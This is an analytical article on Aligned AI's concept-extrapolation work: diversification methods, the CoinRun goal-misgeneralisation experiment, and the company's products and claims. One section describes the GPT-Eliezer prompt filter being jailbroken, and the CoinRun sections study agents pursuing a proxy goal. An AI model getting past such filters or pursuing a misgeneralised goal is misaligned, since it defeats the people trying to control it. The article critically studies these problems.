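At a mix rate of 50%, the heads share 0 bits of information. At 10%, they agree on 90 images out of 100, so one head's answer is a good guide to the other's, and they share about 0.53 bits.

| What the two heads detect | Mix rate | Images on which they disagree | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word; face | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Word; face | 10% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
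| Word; word | Any | None | 1 bit |
| Either sign of happiness; both signs | 50% | 50% | 0.12 bits |

The last row shows that the mutual information penalty can distinguish two pairs of heads that a count of disagreements can't. In the unintended pair, one head answers "happy" if the word or the face is happy, and the other only if both are. These rules also fit every labelled image, and at a mix rate of 50% they disagree on the same images as the intended pair. The intended pair has lower mutual information because only its heads are independent of each other.

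At a mix rate of 10%, the intended pair still does better than two heads that both read the word, but it no longer has the lowest possible penalty. For a zero penalty with balanced answers, the heads would have to disagree on 50 images out of 100, but only 10 contain a conflict. On each of the other 40, one head would have to classify a smiling face marked "HAPPY" as sad, or make the opposite mistake. The accuracy term discourages such mistakes because they contradict the labelled images. Training therefore reaches a compromise between accuracy and disagreement that depends on $\lambda_1$. A high weight encourages mistakes on ordinary images, while a low one may let both heads keep reading the word.

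Daniels and colleagues prove that, in general, the penalty is zero for the correct pair only if the mix rate equals $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of unlabelled images that have each feature. For balanced features this is 0.5. If each feature appeared in a tenth of the images, it would be 0.18. A developer can't count on real data having the right rate, and would already have to know both features to calculate it.

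### Models with different gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, found a way to diversify that needs no unlabelled images during training. It compares how models would react to small changes in their input. The gradient of a model's score lists how much the score would change if each input feature increased slightly. For two models $g_1$ and $g_2$ and an input $h$, the method computes

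$$\delta(h) = \nabla_h g_1^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^{\star}(h)$$

where the star marks the score of the answer each model ranks highest. The product is large if both models respond strongly to the same features. In practice $h$ is often a list of features that an earlier network has extracted rather than the raw pixels. Training adds this product, over all pairs of models and all training points, to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

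In a simplified case, let one number in $h$ stand for the word and another for the smile. A model that uses only the word has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and one that uses only the smile has $(0, 1)$. The dot product of these gradients is 0, whereas it is 1 for two models that both use only the word. All of these models give the right answers on the labelled images, so only the penalty distinguishes the two pairs. The word model and the smile model give increasingly different answers as inputs move away from the training data.

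Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label by itself. They then scrambled three of the four to see which one a model had used. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, in per cent. The ceiling is the accuracy of the same type of network when only that picture predicted the label in training.

| Picture that still predicts the label | Ceiling | 32 ordinary models | 32 diversified models | 96 diversified models |
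|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7 | 99.7 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| House number | 89.7 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| Item of clothing | 77.4 | 51.2 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| Photograph | 68.7 | 50.1 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

All 32 ordinary models, which differed only in their random starting points, used only the handwritten digit. The penalty also produced models that used each of the other three pictures, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the digit. These figures depend on someone picking the best model for each picture. Teney and colleagues stress that this choice requires information from outside the training data, such as a few unfamiliar examples or an expert's inspection. Their gains on more realistic images were modest. On photographs of people's activities in unusual places, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%.

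Lee and colleagues ran their own version of the gradient method on Waterbirds-CC and got a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, slightly below that of two independently trained models. The comparison is a bit unfair to the method, because Lee and colleagues used only two models and Teney and colleagues had used between 8 and 96. It still suggests that unlabelled images with conflicts in them help a great deal when there are few models.

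### Independent tests of diversification

The dependence on those images was the main finding of *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL and at IBM, tested DivDis alongside D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains models one after another and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the earlier ones on every unlabelled image. In most experiments, the researchers assumed that someone would always pick the best model afterwards, so their results are optimistic for both methods.

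They used the digits joined to cars and trucks, and varied how often the two features conflicted in the unlabelled pictures. DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time and D-BAT when they always did, as expected from their penalties. At other rates, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and changing the weight of the penalty or the number of models didn't make up for the loss. This is the most relevant result for a company hoping to detect rare conflicts, because both methods got worse as conflicts became rare.

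The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and several methods of pretraining, which is training on other images before the task. On two datasets, the second-best network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no network was best on both. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, predicted these results poorly. The network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely when combined with DivDis.

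They also showed that a developer can't choose the network and the unlabelled data separately. In one experiment with D-BAT, they used the same labelled photographs with two different sets of unlabelled images. A simple fully connected network scored 89.2% with one set and 55.4% with the other. A ResNet, a common type of image network, scored 56.7% and 77.0% on the same two sets. The rule that is easiest to learn depends on the architecture, and the unlabelled images helped only if they contradicted the rule that the network would otherwise have learned.

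Increasing the number of heads from two to five brought no meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse with very large numbers of heads. Benoit and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to rely on adding heads. Suppose there are two new images and the right answer to both is "happy". Three heads answer sad and sad, sad and happy, and happy and sad. Any two of them agree on at most one image, so the set is diverse, yet none of them gets more than one image right. The same can happen with any number of images $n$ and as many as $2n-1$ heads. Diversity helps only because networks' architecture and pretraining already incline them towards features that make sense.

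This gives less reason to hope that a developer can make up for a missing candidate by asking for more candidates. It doesn't contradict the collage experiment, where larger collections found the harder pictures more reliably. That experiment used the gradient penalty, and each collage had four separate features to discover.

Researchers have since tried to relax some of these requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train models to make different predictions without a separate set of unfamiliar images. The more recent *DIVERSE* describes a search for variants of a trained network that match its accuracy but make different predictions. It adjusts small added layers instead of retraining the network, so each variant takes less computation to produce. The developer still has to find out which variant, if any, has learned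 the intended feature.

### Confident disagreement on a few images

The version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 deals directly with the mix rate. The developer chooses a lower bound on it, meaning a share of the unlabelled images that surely contain a conflict. Training then asks the heads to disagree only on that share, and leaves them free on the rest. For two heads, a simplified form of the penalty is

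$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{x \in T_{01}} -\log\left[p_1^0(x)\,p_2^1(x)\right] + \sum_{x \in T_{10}} -\log\left[p_1^1(x)\,p_2^0(x)\right]\right)$$

$N$ is the number of unlabelled images, and $p_1^0(x)$ is the probability that the first head gives to answer 0 for image $x$. The set $T_{01}$ contains the images for which the first head is already most likely to answer 0 and the second to answer 1, and $T_{10}$ contains the images for which they are most likely to give the reverse answers. The lower bound fixes how many images go into each set. In the experiments, it rose gradually from zero during training so that the heads didn't have to disagree before they had learned anything.

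With 100 HappyFaces images and a lower bound of 10%, each set would contain five images. If the true mix rate is 10%, a head for words and a head for faces can disagree confidently on exactly those ten images, and their penalty is zero. It is also zero if the true rate is 50%, because nothing penalises further disagreement. But if the developer sets the bound at 50% and the true rate is 10%, the heads must again make 40 mistakes to avoid the penalty. Splitting the bound between two sets also rules out a pair in which one head detects at least one sign of happiness and the other detects both signs together, since those heads disagree in only one direction.

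Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty whenever the bounds don't exceed the true rates. They add that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for learning the correct pair. Ordinary training on the labelled images also meets it, but usually finds only one feature.

In the paper's experiments on six datasets, ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the bound was valid and fairly close to the true mix rate. HappyFaces wasn't among the six, so the results don't confirm the 2022 scores. The tests also weren't independent, because Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote the paper and Aligned AI paid for part of the work.

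In one experiment, ACE's accuracy depended heavily on the bound. On the original Waterbirds, where a few labelled birds appear on the wrong background, ACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with a bound of 50%. DivDis reached 67.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. With a bound of 10%, ACE reached only 53.9%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. A low bound is safe according to the proof, but it can be too weak to make the heads separate.

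A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can train with many bounds and keep the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the penalty on held-back images. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones. Daniels and colleagues call their threshold for a noticeable worsening somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it using the true mix rates and test results, which a developer wouldn't have.

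They also note that, whatever bound is chosen, heads can learn to disagree by using an unrelated feature while still doing well on the labelled images. With HappyFaces, one head might read the word while the other combined the word with something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Asking a person to choose between those two heads would not produce a classifier for smiles.

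## The CoinRun experiment of 2023

In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues tried concept extrapolation on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. Unlike the classifiers trained on HappyFaces, which only answered questions about pictures, an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and a wrong interpretation can misdirect it for hundreds of steps. An ordinary agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels once it could be anywhere. Their agent, which used the company's algorithm ACE and one answer from a person, got it in 71.70%.

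### A game with the coin at the end

CoinRun is a simple platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it at OpenAI to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts on the far left and has to reach a single coin on the far right without touching the obstacles in between, some of which move. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character touches an obstacle or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many different levels as they want.

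The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained needed a surprising number of training levels to do well on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and those trained on 16,000 still did noticeably worse. But the new levels also had the coin on the far right, so these tests couldn't distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that runs to the right.

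To make that distinction, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right end beside a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by chance, so the researchers measured how often the character would have hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so it may not have ignored it completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) later found signs that an agent trained in this way doesn't represent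 the coin in its internal state at all.

Although the reward function was correct, the agent's actor and critic also learned different goals from each other. The actor, which chooses actions, learned to keep moving right. The critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training, learned to assign high value to being at the wall at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the character could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back, but this one carried on through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

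### What counts as misgeneralising a goal

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would separate this behaviour from mere incompetence. They start from a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces, and compare two explanations of it. Either an agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or a "device" is following some fixed rule $d$ without pursuing anything. Adding up all the reward functions and all the rules, each weighted by its plausibility beforehand ($\eta$), gives the probability of the trajectory under each explanation:

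$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ for its trajectories there.

The researchers calculated both sums for a 20-by-20 grid with one goal square. They constructed the path of a policy that keeps going to the goal's training position after the goal has moved. The formulas gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. They also constructed a policy that has memorised one route and moves at random from any other starting square, and for this one the probability was 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. In CoinRun,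 people have to judge by watching the agent and by tests such as the invisible coin.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn to achieve the goal there much faster than by starting from scratch. If an agent couldn't get the coin even with some extra training, its failure would show a lack of skill.

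Armstrong and colleagues use a more compact version. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones and $R$ the intended reward function. Write $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible wherever the agent is. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises its goal if there is another reward function $R'$ such that

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{in both } \mathcal{E} \text{ and } \mathcal{E}'$$

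$$\pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{in } \mathcal{E} \text{ but not in } \mathcal{E}'$$

In CoinRun, $R$ gives 1 when the character first gets the coin, and $R'$ gives 1 when it first reaches the right end of the level. In the training levels, the agent behaves as if it is maximising $R'$, but maximising $R$ would lead to the same behaviour. In the new levels, the agent still behaves as if it is maximising $R'$, although maximising $R$ would now require different behaviour.

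This version is easier to apply, but $\approx$ depends on an unstated judgement about how similar two policies have to be. The policies can also behave alike in many of the new levels. If the coin lies on the way to the right end, an agent will get it whichever of the two goals it has. The share of coins collected is therefore a rather imprecise measure of what an agent is pursuing.

### The fix for a developer who knows the problem

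A developer who knows that the coin's position is misleading can fix the problem with a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. Randomizing the coin's position in more training levels helped further.

Shah and colleagues confirmed this with a different learning algorithm and a network that had some memory of earlier steps. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to go to the end, while one trained with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% went for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. Agents in the maze with the cheese had needed much more variety in training, so CoinRun seems to be an easy case.

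Both remedies depend on rewards from levels in which the coin isn't at the end, so someone has to think of moving it before training finishes. Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope when nobody had thought of this. Their agent would encounter moved coins only after it had stopped receiving rewards.

### How the ACE agent found a second goal

The procedure had six steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, which showed it which situations brought a reward and which didn't.
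2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly to the right. It saved the images from the first 50 steps of each and received no reward.
3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$. The first corresponded to reaching the right end and the second to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the one that showed success.
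5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using $R_1$ as its reward.
6. The researchers tested it on 50,000 different levels of the same kind.

Each example that ACE analysed consisted of two successive images, because a single image doesn't show which way a jumping character is moving. A grey bar across the top encoded the action the agent had taken. Armstrong and colleagues state that the new levels gave the agent no reward information, even implicitly. This matters because getting the coin ends a level in the original game, and that sudden ending could reveal that the coin is the goal.

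The exploration produced at most 2,500 moments. Since $R$ and $R'$ each reward only a first arrival, they could disagree on no more than 100 of them, or 4%, and probably disagreed on far fewer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that even an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 steps to finish one of their levels, so a character that was only exploring would seldom have reached the right end in 50 steps. Most of the useful evidence must have come from the times it ran into a coin away from the right end. If so, ACE worked with the kind of rare conflict that the company had wanted its image methods to handle, though Armstrong and colleagues give no count of the conflicts. According to Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, Armstrong said he had seen good progress with half as many examples.

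ACE looked for candidate goals in the images, where the coin is visible even if the agent's training gave it no reason to notice it. It didn't have to find the coin inside the original agent, which matters if Trinh and colleagues are right that the agent doesn't represent the coin. This is a sensible way to look for a missing goal, because an agent's features reflect what helped it earn reward in training, and a feature that made no difference then may matter later.

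The person's choice in step 4 supplies one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. This is enough only because ACE has already reduced the possibilities to two. The person must also be able to tell the two images apart, which might be harder when the candidates resemble each other more closely. For example, a picture of the character beside the end wall could score highly both for "be at the wall" and for "be as far right as possible", and Langosco and colleagues had shown that these two goals can lead to different behavior. Armstrong and colleagues expected that agents would eventually make the choice themselves, but left this for later papers.

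### Pursuing both goals at once

An agent can also skip the question. Armstrong and colleagues tested a "prudent" agent, which never learns which candidate is right and maximises their average:

$$R_{\text{prudent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_0 + R_1)$$

Unlike the sum of logarithms Armstrong had suggested earlier, a plain average lets an agent abandon one goal for the other. This did little harm here because reaching the right end and getting the coin each bring at most one reward per level, so neither can outweigh the other. But if the character can do only one of them in a level, the average favours the easier one.

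The rules of the game may also have made the prudent agent's task harder. If getting the coin ends the level, as in the original version, an agent that takes the coin first loses the reward for reaching the right end. Its best strategy would be to run to the end and then come back for the coin, a longer trip with more chances to die. An agent told to pursue only the coin can go straight to it.

### What the success rates measure

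For comparison, the researchers used a baseline that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, regardless of what is on the screen.

| Agent | What it had from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | Nothing | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 8% |
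| Prudent agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 22% |
| ACE agent with human choice | Images without rewards, one human choice and further training | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 36% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent because 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. The agent got 21% more coins, though the phrase alone might lead readers to think it got four times as many.

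The ratio is also fragile because its denominator is small. With the same two agents, it would have been nearly nine if the baseline had scored two points higher, and about three if it had scored two points lower. The baseline also isn't ideal, because it runs blindly into monsters and lava that a trained agent avoids. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent's whole advantage comes from surviving longer. In that case, the standard agent made no progress towards seeking coins, and a fourfold improvement on that progress is meaningless. A test with an invisible coin would have given a better baseline, since it measures how many coins an agent with the same skills gets by accident.

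The 12.57-point difference between the two trained agents is a better summary because it doesn't depend on the baseline. These rates are hard to compare with those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the original one. They also report that one of the original researchers considered the new scoring method reasonable and confirmed that the earlier work had used a different baseline.

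The share of the gap closed can be read as a success rate on the levels where an agent has to do better than stumble to the right. In more than half of the test levels, a character that stumbles to the right gets the coin anyway, so those levels reveal little about an agent's goal. If the ACE agent gets the coin in all of those levels, it gets it in 36% of the remaining ones. On the same assumption, the standard agent gets it in 8% of them.

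### Whether this solves goal misgeneralisation

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* describes its evidence much better in its conclusion than in its title. Armstrong and colleagues claim in the introduction to show that the problem is solvable. In the conclusion, they call success in one test environment "a good start" and hope that the paper is "just the first step" towards agents that extend their goals to any new environment.

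Chance in the selection of test levels can't explain the result. With a success rate of $p$ over $n$ levels, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.717 \times 0.283}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. The ACE agent and the standard agent are more than 40 standard errors of their difference apart.

However, this calculation accounts only for chance variation between levels. Training results also vary by chance, but Armstrong and colleagues give one success rate for each kind of agent and do not report the spread over repeated training runs. Cobbe and colleagues had repeated their main experiment five times, and Shah and colleagues ten. One training run of Langosco and colleagues' agent took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a few more runs should have been feasible.

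It is also unclear how much better an agent could have done. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that agents with enough training would play nearly perfectly, but they always put the coin at the far right. A coin in a random place may require the character to turn back or attempt an awkward jump, and some coins may be almost impossible to get. The researchers didn't report results for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, which would be the obvious comparison. If such an agent got 85% of the coins, ACE would have closed 55% of the gap between the baseline and what was possible, rather than 36%.

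It is also not known why the ACE agent failed to get the coin in 28.3% of levels. The character might have died on the way, which would be a failure of skill, or it might have run past the coin to the right end, which would suggest that $R_1$ was a poor estimate of the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths separately from levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin. Armstrong and colleagues report only a single total, so readers can't tell how much goal misgeneralisation remained. The agent trained on its new goal for only 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of its original training, so inexperience could account for many of the failures.

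Those extra steps also make the comparison with the standard agent uneven. The ACE agent explored and practised in levels with randomly placed coins, whereas the standard agent went straight into the test. A fairer control, which would have been easy to run, is an agent that practised for the same 100,000 steps but with $R_0$, the reward for going right. Without that control, we can only guess how much practice alone would add. It would probably be less than 12 points, since the additional training was short and the levels were otherwise like the ones the agent already knew.

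The experiment's most serious limit is that the company withheld the algorithm, ACE. As far as Armstrong and colleagues knew, nobody had used diversification in reinforcement learning before, so their idea of applying it to reward functions may be more valuable than ACE itself. They could have tested this by replacing ACE in step 3 with a published method such as DivDis. Without that comparison or the details of ACE, outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment or find out whether it needed a proprietary algorithm.

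### What the behaviour of the agents shows

The ACE agent's movements are the best evidence that its goal had changed. In one level, both agents jump over the coin on their way to the right. The standard agent reaches the wall at the end and jumps up and down against it until time runs out, while the ACE agent turns round and goes back for the coin. Neither greater skill at avoiding monsters nor a stronger tendency to move right would explain this.

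In another level, the coin lies near some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left, apparently because it would have to get past the monsters to reach the right end. An agent would have a reason to wait here if its goal were to go right rather than to get the coin. The ACE agent jumps straight to the coin and wins before the monsters can get near it.

The researchers selected these levels and don't report how often such behaviour occurred. They could easily have measured this by counting the levels in which an agent passed the coin and came back. But even these anecdotes rule out the possibility that the ACE agent merely ran better and happened to hit more coins.

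The prudent agent's result is less striking than 71.70%, but in one respect it is better evidence, because nobody told this agent which goal was right and it had no rewards from the new levels. It still got the coin 6.29 percentage points more often than the standard agent. It could learn about coins away from the wall only from the unlabelled images, so unless the gain came from additional practice, ACE must have used those images to produce a candidate that at least roughly tracked the coin. This is some evidence that an algorithm can find the right candidate for an agent, not only for a classifier.

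The evidence comes from one game, and CoinRun suits the method well. It has two obvious goals that coincide exactly in training, and a picture of each clearly shows the difference. Armstrong and colleagues predicted that ACE should be able to solve many of the other test problems for goal misgeneralisation. The mazes of Langosco and colleagues would have been a natural next test, because "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" differ in much the same way as "go right" and "get the coin".

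Another of their games would have been a harder test. An agent opens chests with keys and gets a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Picking up a key had never brought a reward, so the training rewards already contradicted the goal the agent seemed to have learned. A method that looks for several reward functions compatible with those rewards might find only the correct one, leaving a person nothing to choose between. Any improvement would then have to come from further training in the new levels.

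## Products, publicity and the company's later record, 2022 to 2026

Aligned AI announced or claimed five products: ACE, a filter for chatbot prompts, and three tools called faAIr, EquitAI and ClassifAI. Only ACE is known to have used concept extrapolation, and the company kept ACE private. Outsiders could examine the prompt filter far more closely, but it drew little on the founders' theory.

### A filter for ChatGPT

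OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users quickly found ways to get answers that its developers had tried to prevent, a practice known as jailbreaking. On 6 December, Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a separate language model should assess each prompt before ChatGPT received it. The idea and design were Gorman's. In their tests, they also used ChatGPT as the second model, instructing it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky as a suspicious safety engineer. They warned it that hackers would send malicious prompts and asked it whether each prompt was safe to pass on.

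Armstrong and Gorman wrote that in their tests so far the filter "eliminates jailbreaking", and they put examples on the code-sharing site GitHub. Readers reported in the comments that they could get past it. Gorman replied to one of them that ChatGPT gave no dangerous answer to the reader's prompt, and the reader responded with an example that did lead a language model to a harmful answer. Another reader submitted four harmless requests, including one to retell *Beowulf* as a television theme song, and the filter rejected all four. A stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests, but readers also got harmful prompts past this one.

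Part of the problem was that the second model received the suspect prompt and its own instructions as one piece of text, so it could confuse the two. Armstrong thought the eventual solution was to retrain the model to keep them apart. Until then, he suggested marking the start and end of the prompt with a random string of characters. One commenter doubted this would be enough. Another pointed out that the model had to answer yes or no before giving its reasoning, so the reasoning could only justify a decision already made. Armstrong agreed and said they would reverse the order.

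Another comment questioned whether the idea was new, since OpenAI already seemed to be running a separate moderation model on users' prompts. Gorman hadn't known this, and wondered why that model had failed so often in the days since ChatGPT's release. The company later described its filter as the first open-source prompt evaluator, which is a narrower claim than having had the idea first.

The filter did not form several interpretations of "dangerous" and choose between them. It relied on whatever ChatGPT had already learned about danger.

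### Tools for measuring and reducing gender bias

In September 2023 Aligned AI and Haia, another Oxford organisation, published a ranking of 13 chatbots by gender bias. They used faAIr, which compares a model's output for prompts about men with its output for otherwise similar prompts about women and averages the results over many prompts. SiliconANGLE's *A new study finds ChatGPT is quite gender-biased* (2023) reports that the researchers asked how much information gender gives about the next tokens (words or pieces of words) a model produces.

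That description fits mutual information, which DivDis uses to compare two heads, although SiliconANGLE does not give faAIr's formula. Suppose a model completes sentences about people's jobs with either "doctor" or "nurse", and half the prompts are about men and half about women. If it writes "doctor" for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, the mutual information between gender and the answer is about 0.03 bits. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it is about 0.53 bits.

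OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, Databricks' Dolly 2.0 and Stability AI's StableLM-Tuned-Alpha showed the most bias, and EleutherAI's GPT-J the least. ChatGPT-4 was the most biased model on professional prompts but came near the middle on fictional stories. This kind of measure counts every difference between the sexes as bias, including accurate ones, such as who is likely to be pregnant. It also favours models whose output depends little on the prompt. This may partly explain GPT-J's good score, since it was an older and much weaker model than ChatGPT-4.

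EquitAI was meant to reduce the bias that faAIr measured. Aligned AI's *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, the press release about CoinRun, describes it as an algorithm that constrains language models to produce text without gender bias. The two tools together won a prize at CogX, a London technology festival, for innovation in mitigating algorithmic bias. The release gives no figures for how much bias EquitAI removed or for its effect on the quality of the text. Separating gender from occupation would be a natural use of concept extrapolation, because the two are correlated in so much writing, but the company did not say that EquitAI worked this way.

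Even less is known about ClassifAI. EnSpire Oxford's profile *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, on a University of Oxford website, lists it with ACE and EquitAI among the methods Gorman helped develop, but doesn't explain what it does.

| Product | Function | Concept extrapolation | What outsiders could test | Recognition or patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt evaluator | Screens prompts for a chatbot | No | The filter itself | None reported |
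| faAIr | Measures gender bias | None described | Similar comparisons, but not the exact formula | CogX prize |
| EquitAI | Constrains a model's text | None described | No published test | CogX prize; patent status unclear |
| ClassifAI | Not described | Unknown | No published test | Patent status unclear |
| ACE | Finds several readings of a task | Yes | A version published in 2025 | Patent pending in 2023 |

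### Money, patents and customers

EnSpire Oxford states that ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI "have become IP, patents, and products for the company", but does not say which of them had a patent. Gorman told Kahn in September 2023 that a patent for ACE was pending, meaning that the company had applied for one but had not yet received it.

Aligned AI had just raised $730,000 from angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. They valued the company at $24 million and bought roughly 3% of it. The valuation reflected the hopes of a few investors more than sales. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that the company had relied on angel investment and bootstrapping, or growing on the founders' own resources or early income.

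The sum was also very small compared with some of the company's ambitions. Lev-Ram reported in August 2023 that Gorman's team was building "an alternative to OpenAI", a model that learns concepts similar to people's. Training a large general model costs many times more than $730,000, although a small company could have added its own methods to someone else's model. Kahn, Lev-Ram and the press release name no customers and give no revenue figures.

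### How the company announced the CoinRun result

According to the press release, Aligned AI was the first to surpass CoinRun, and did so by teaching an AI to "think" in human-like concepts. CoinRun has no pass mark, and the company had achieved a higher score than a standard agent.

The release also doesn't mention that Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between the two candidate goals. It states that ACE works out that it should go for the coin without new reward information, "just as a human would". The agent received no new rewards, but the company's best score depended on the person's choice, and the agent that ran without it scored lower. Kahn's article also leaves out the person. He writes that ACE itself tests which goal best explains the new data and repeats the process until it finds one that fits.

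Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and spoke of cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen. The CoinRun paper ends with much more modest claims about one test environment. According to the release, 70% of models never reach production because they generalise poorly. It cites no source for the figure, and companies abandon AI projects for many other reasons, such as cost or a lack of demand.

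Kahn was more careful than the release, writing that the achievement mattered "if it holds up in real-world testing". He also reported that ACE had excelled at detecting toxic language, but did not name the test or give a score. Armstrong suggested to him that ACE could make AI systems easier to interpret, because developers could see what objective a system had learned. The CoinRun experiment gives this some support, since the person involved could recognise both candidate goals from pictures.

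### What happened in the Uber crash

Kahn illustrated the danger of misgeneralisation with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In his account, Uber's training data showed pedestrians only on crosswalks, so the software learned to detect crosswalks instead of people and failed to register the woman, who was crossing elsewhere. The CoinRun paper also uses the crash, but says only that a car trained on images of pedestrians may still hit one who jaywalks.

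The US National Transportation Safety Board found a different and more complicated failure. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but the system repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
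|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was designed to hold back braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer, Volvo, had built in.

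The NTSB named the human operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's safety culture, the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, but not the training images. Fortune, which later published Kahn's article, had reported the changing classifications when the findings came out (Fortune, 2019).

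The example is partly right. The NTSB states that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classified her as one, it might have predicted her path from her speed, even away from a crosswalk. A broader concept of a pedestrian could therefore have helped. But keeping track of her earlier positions could also have helped, and Uber made that change after the crash without needing a new theory of concepts.

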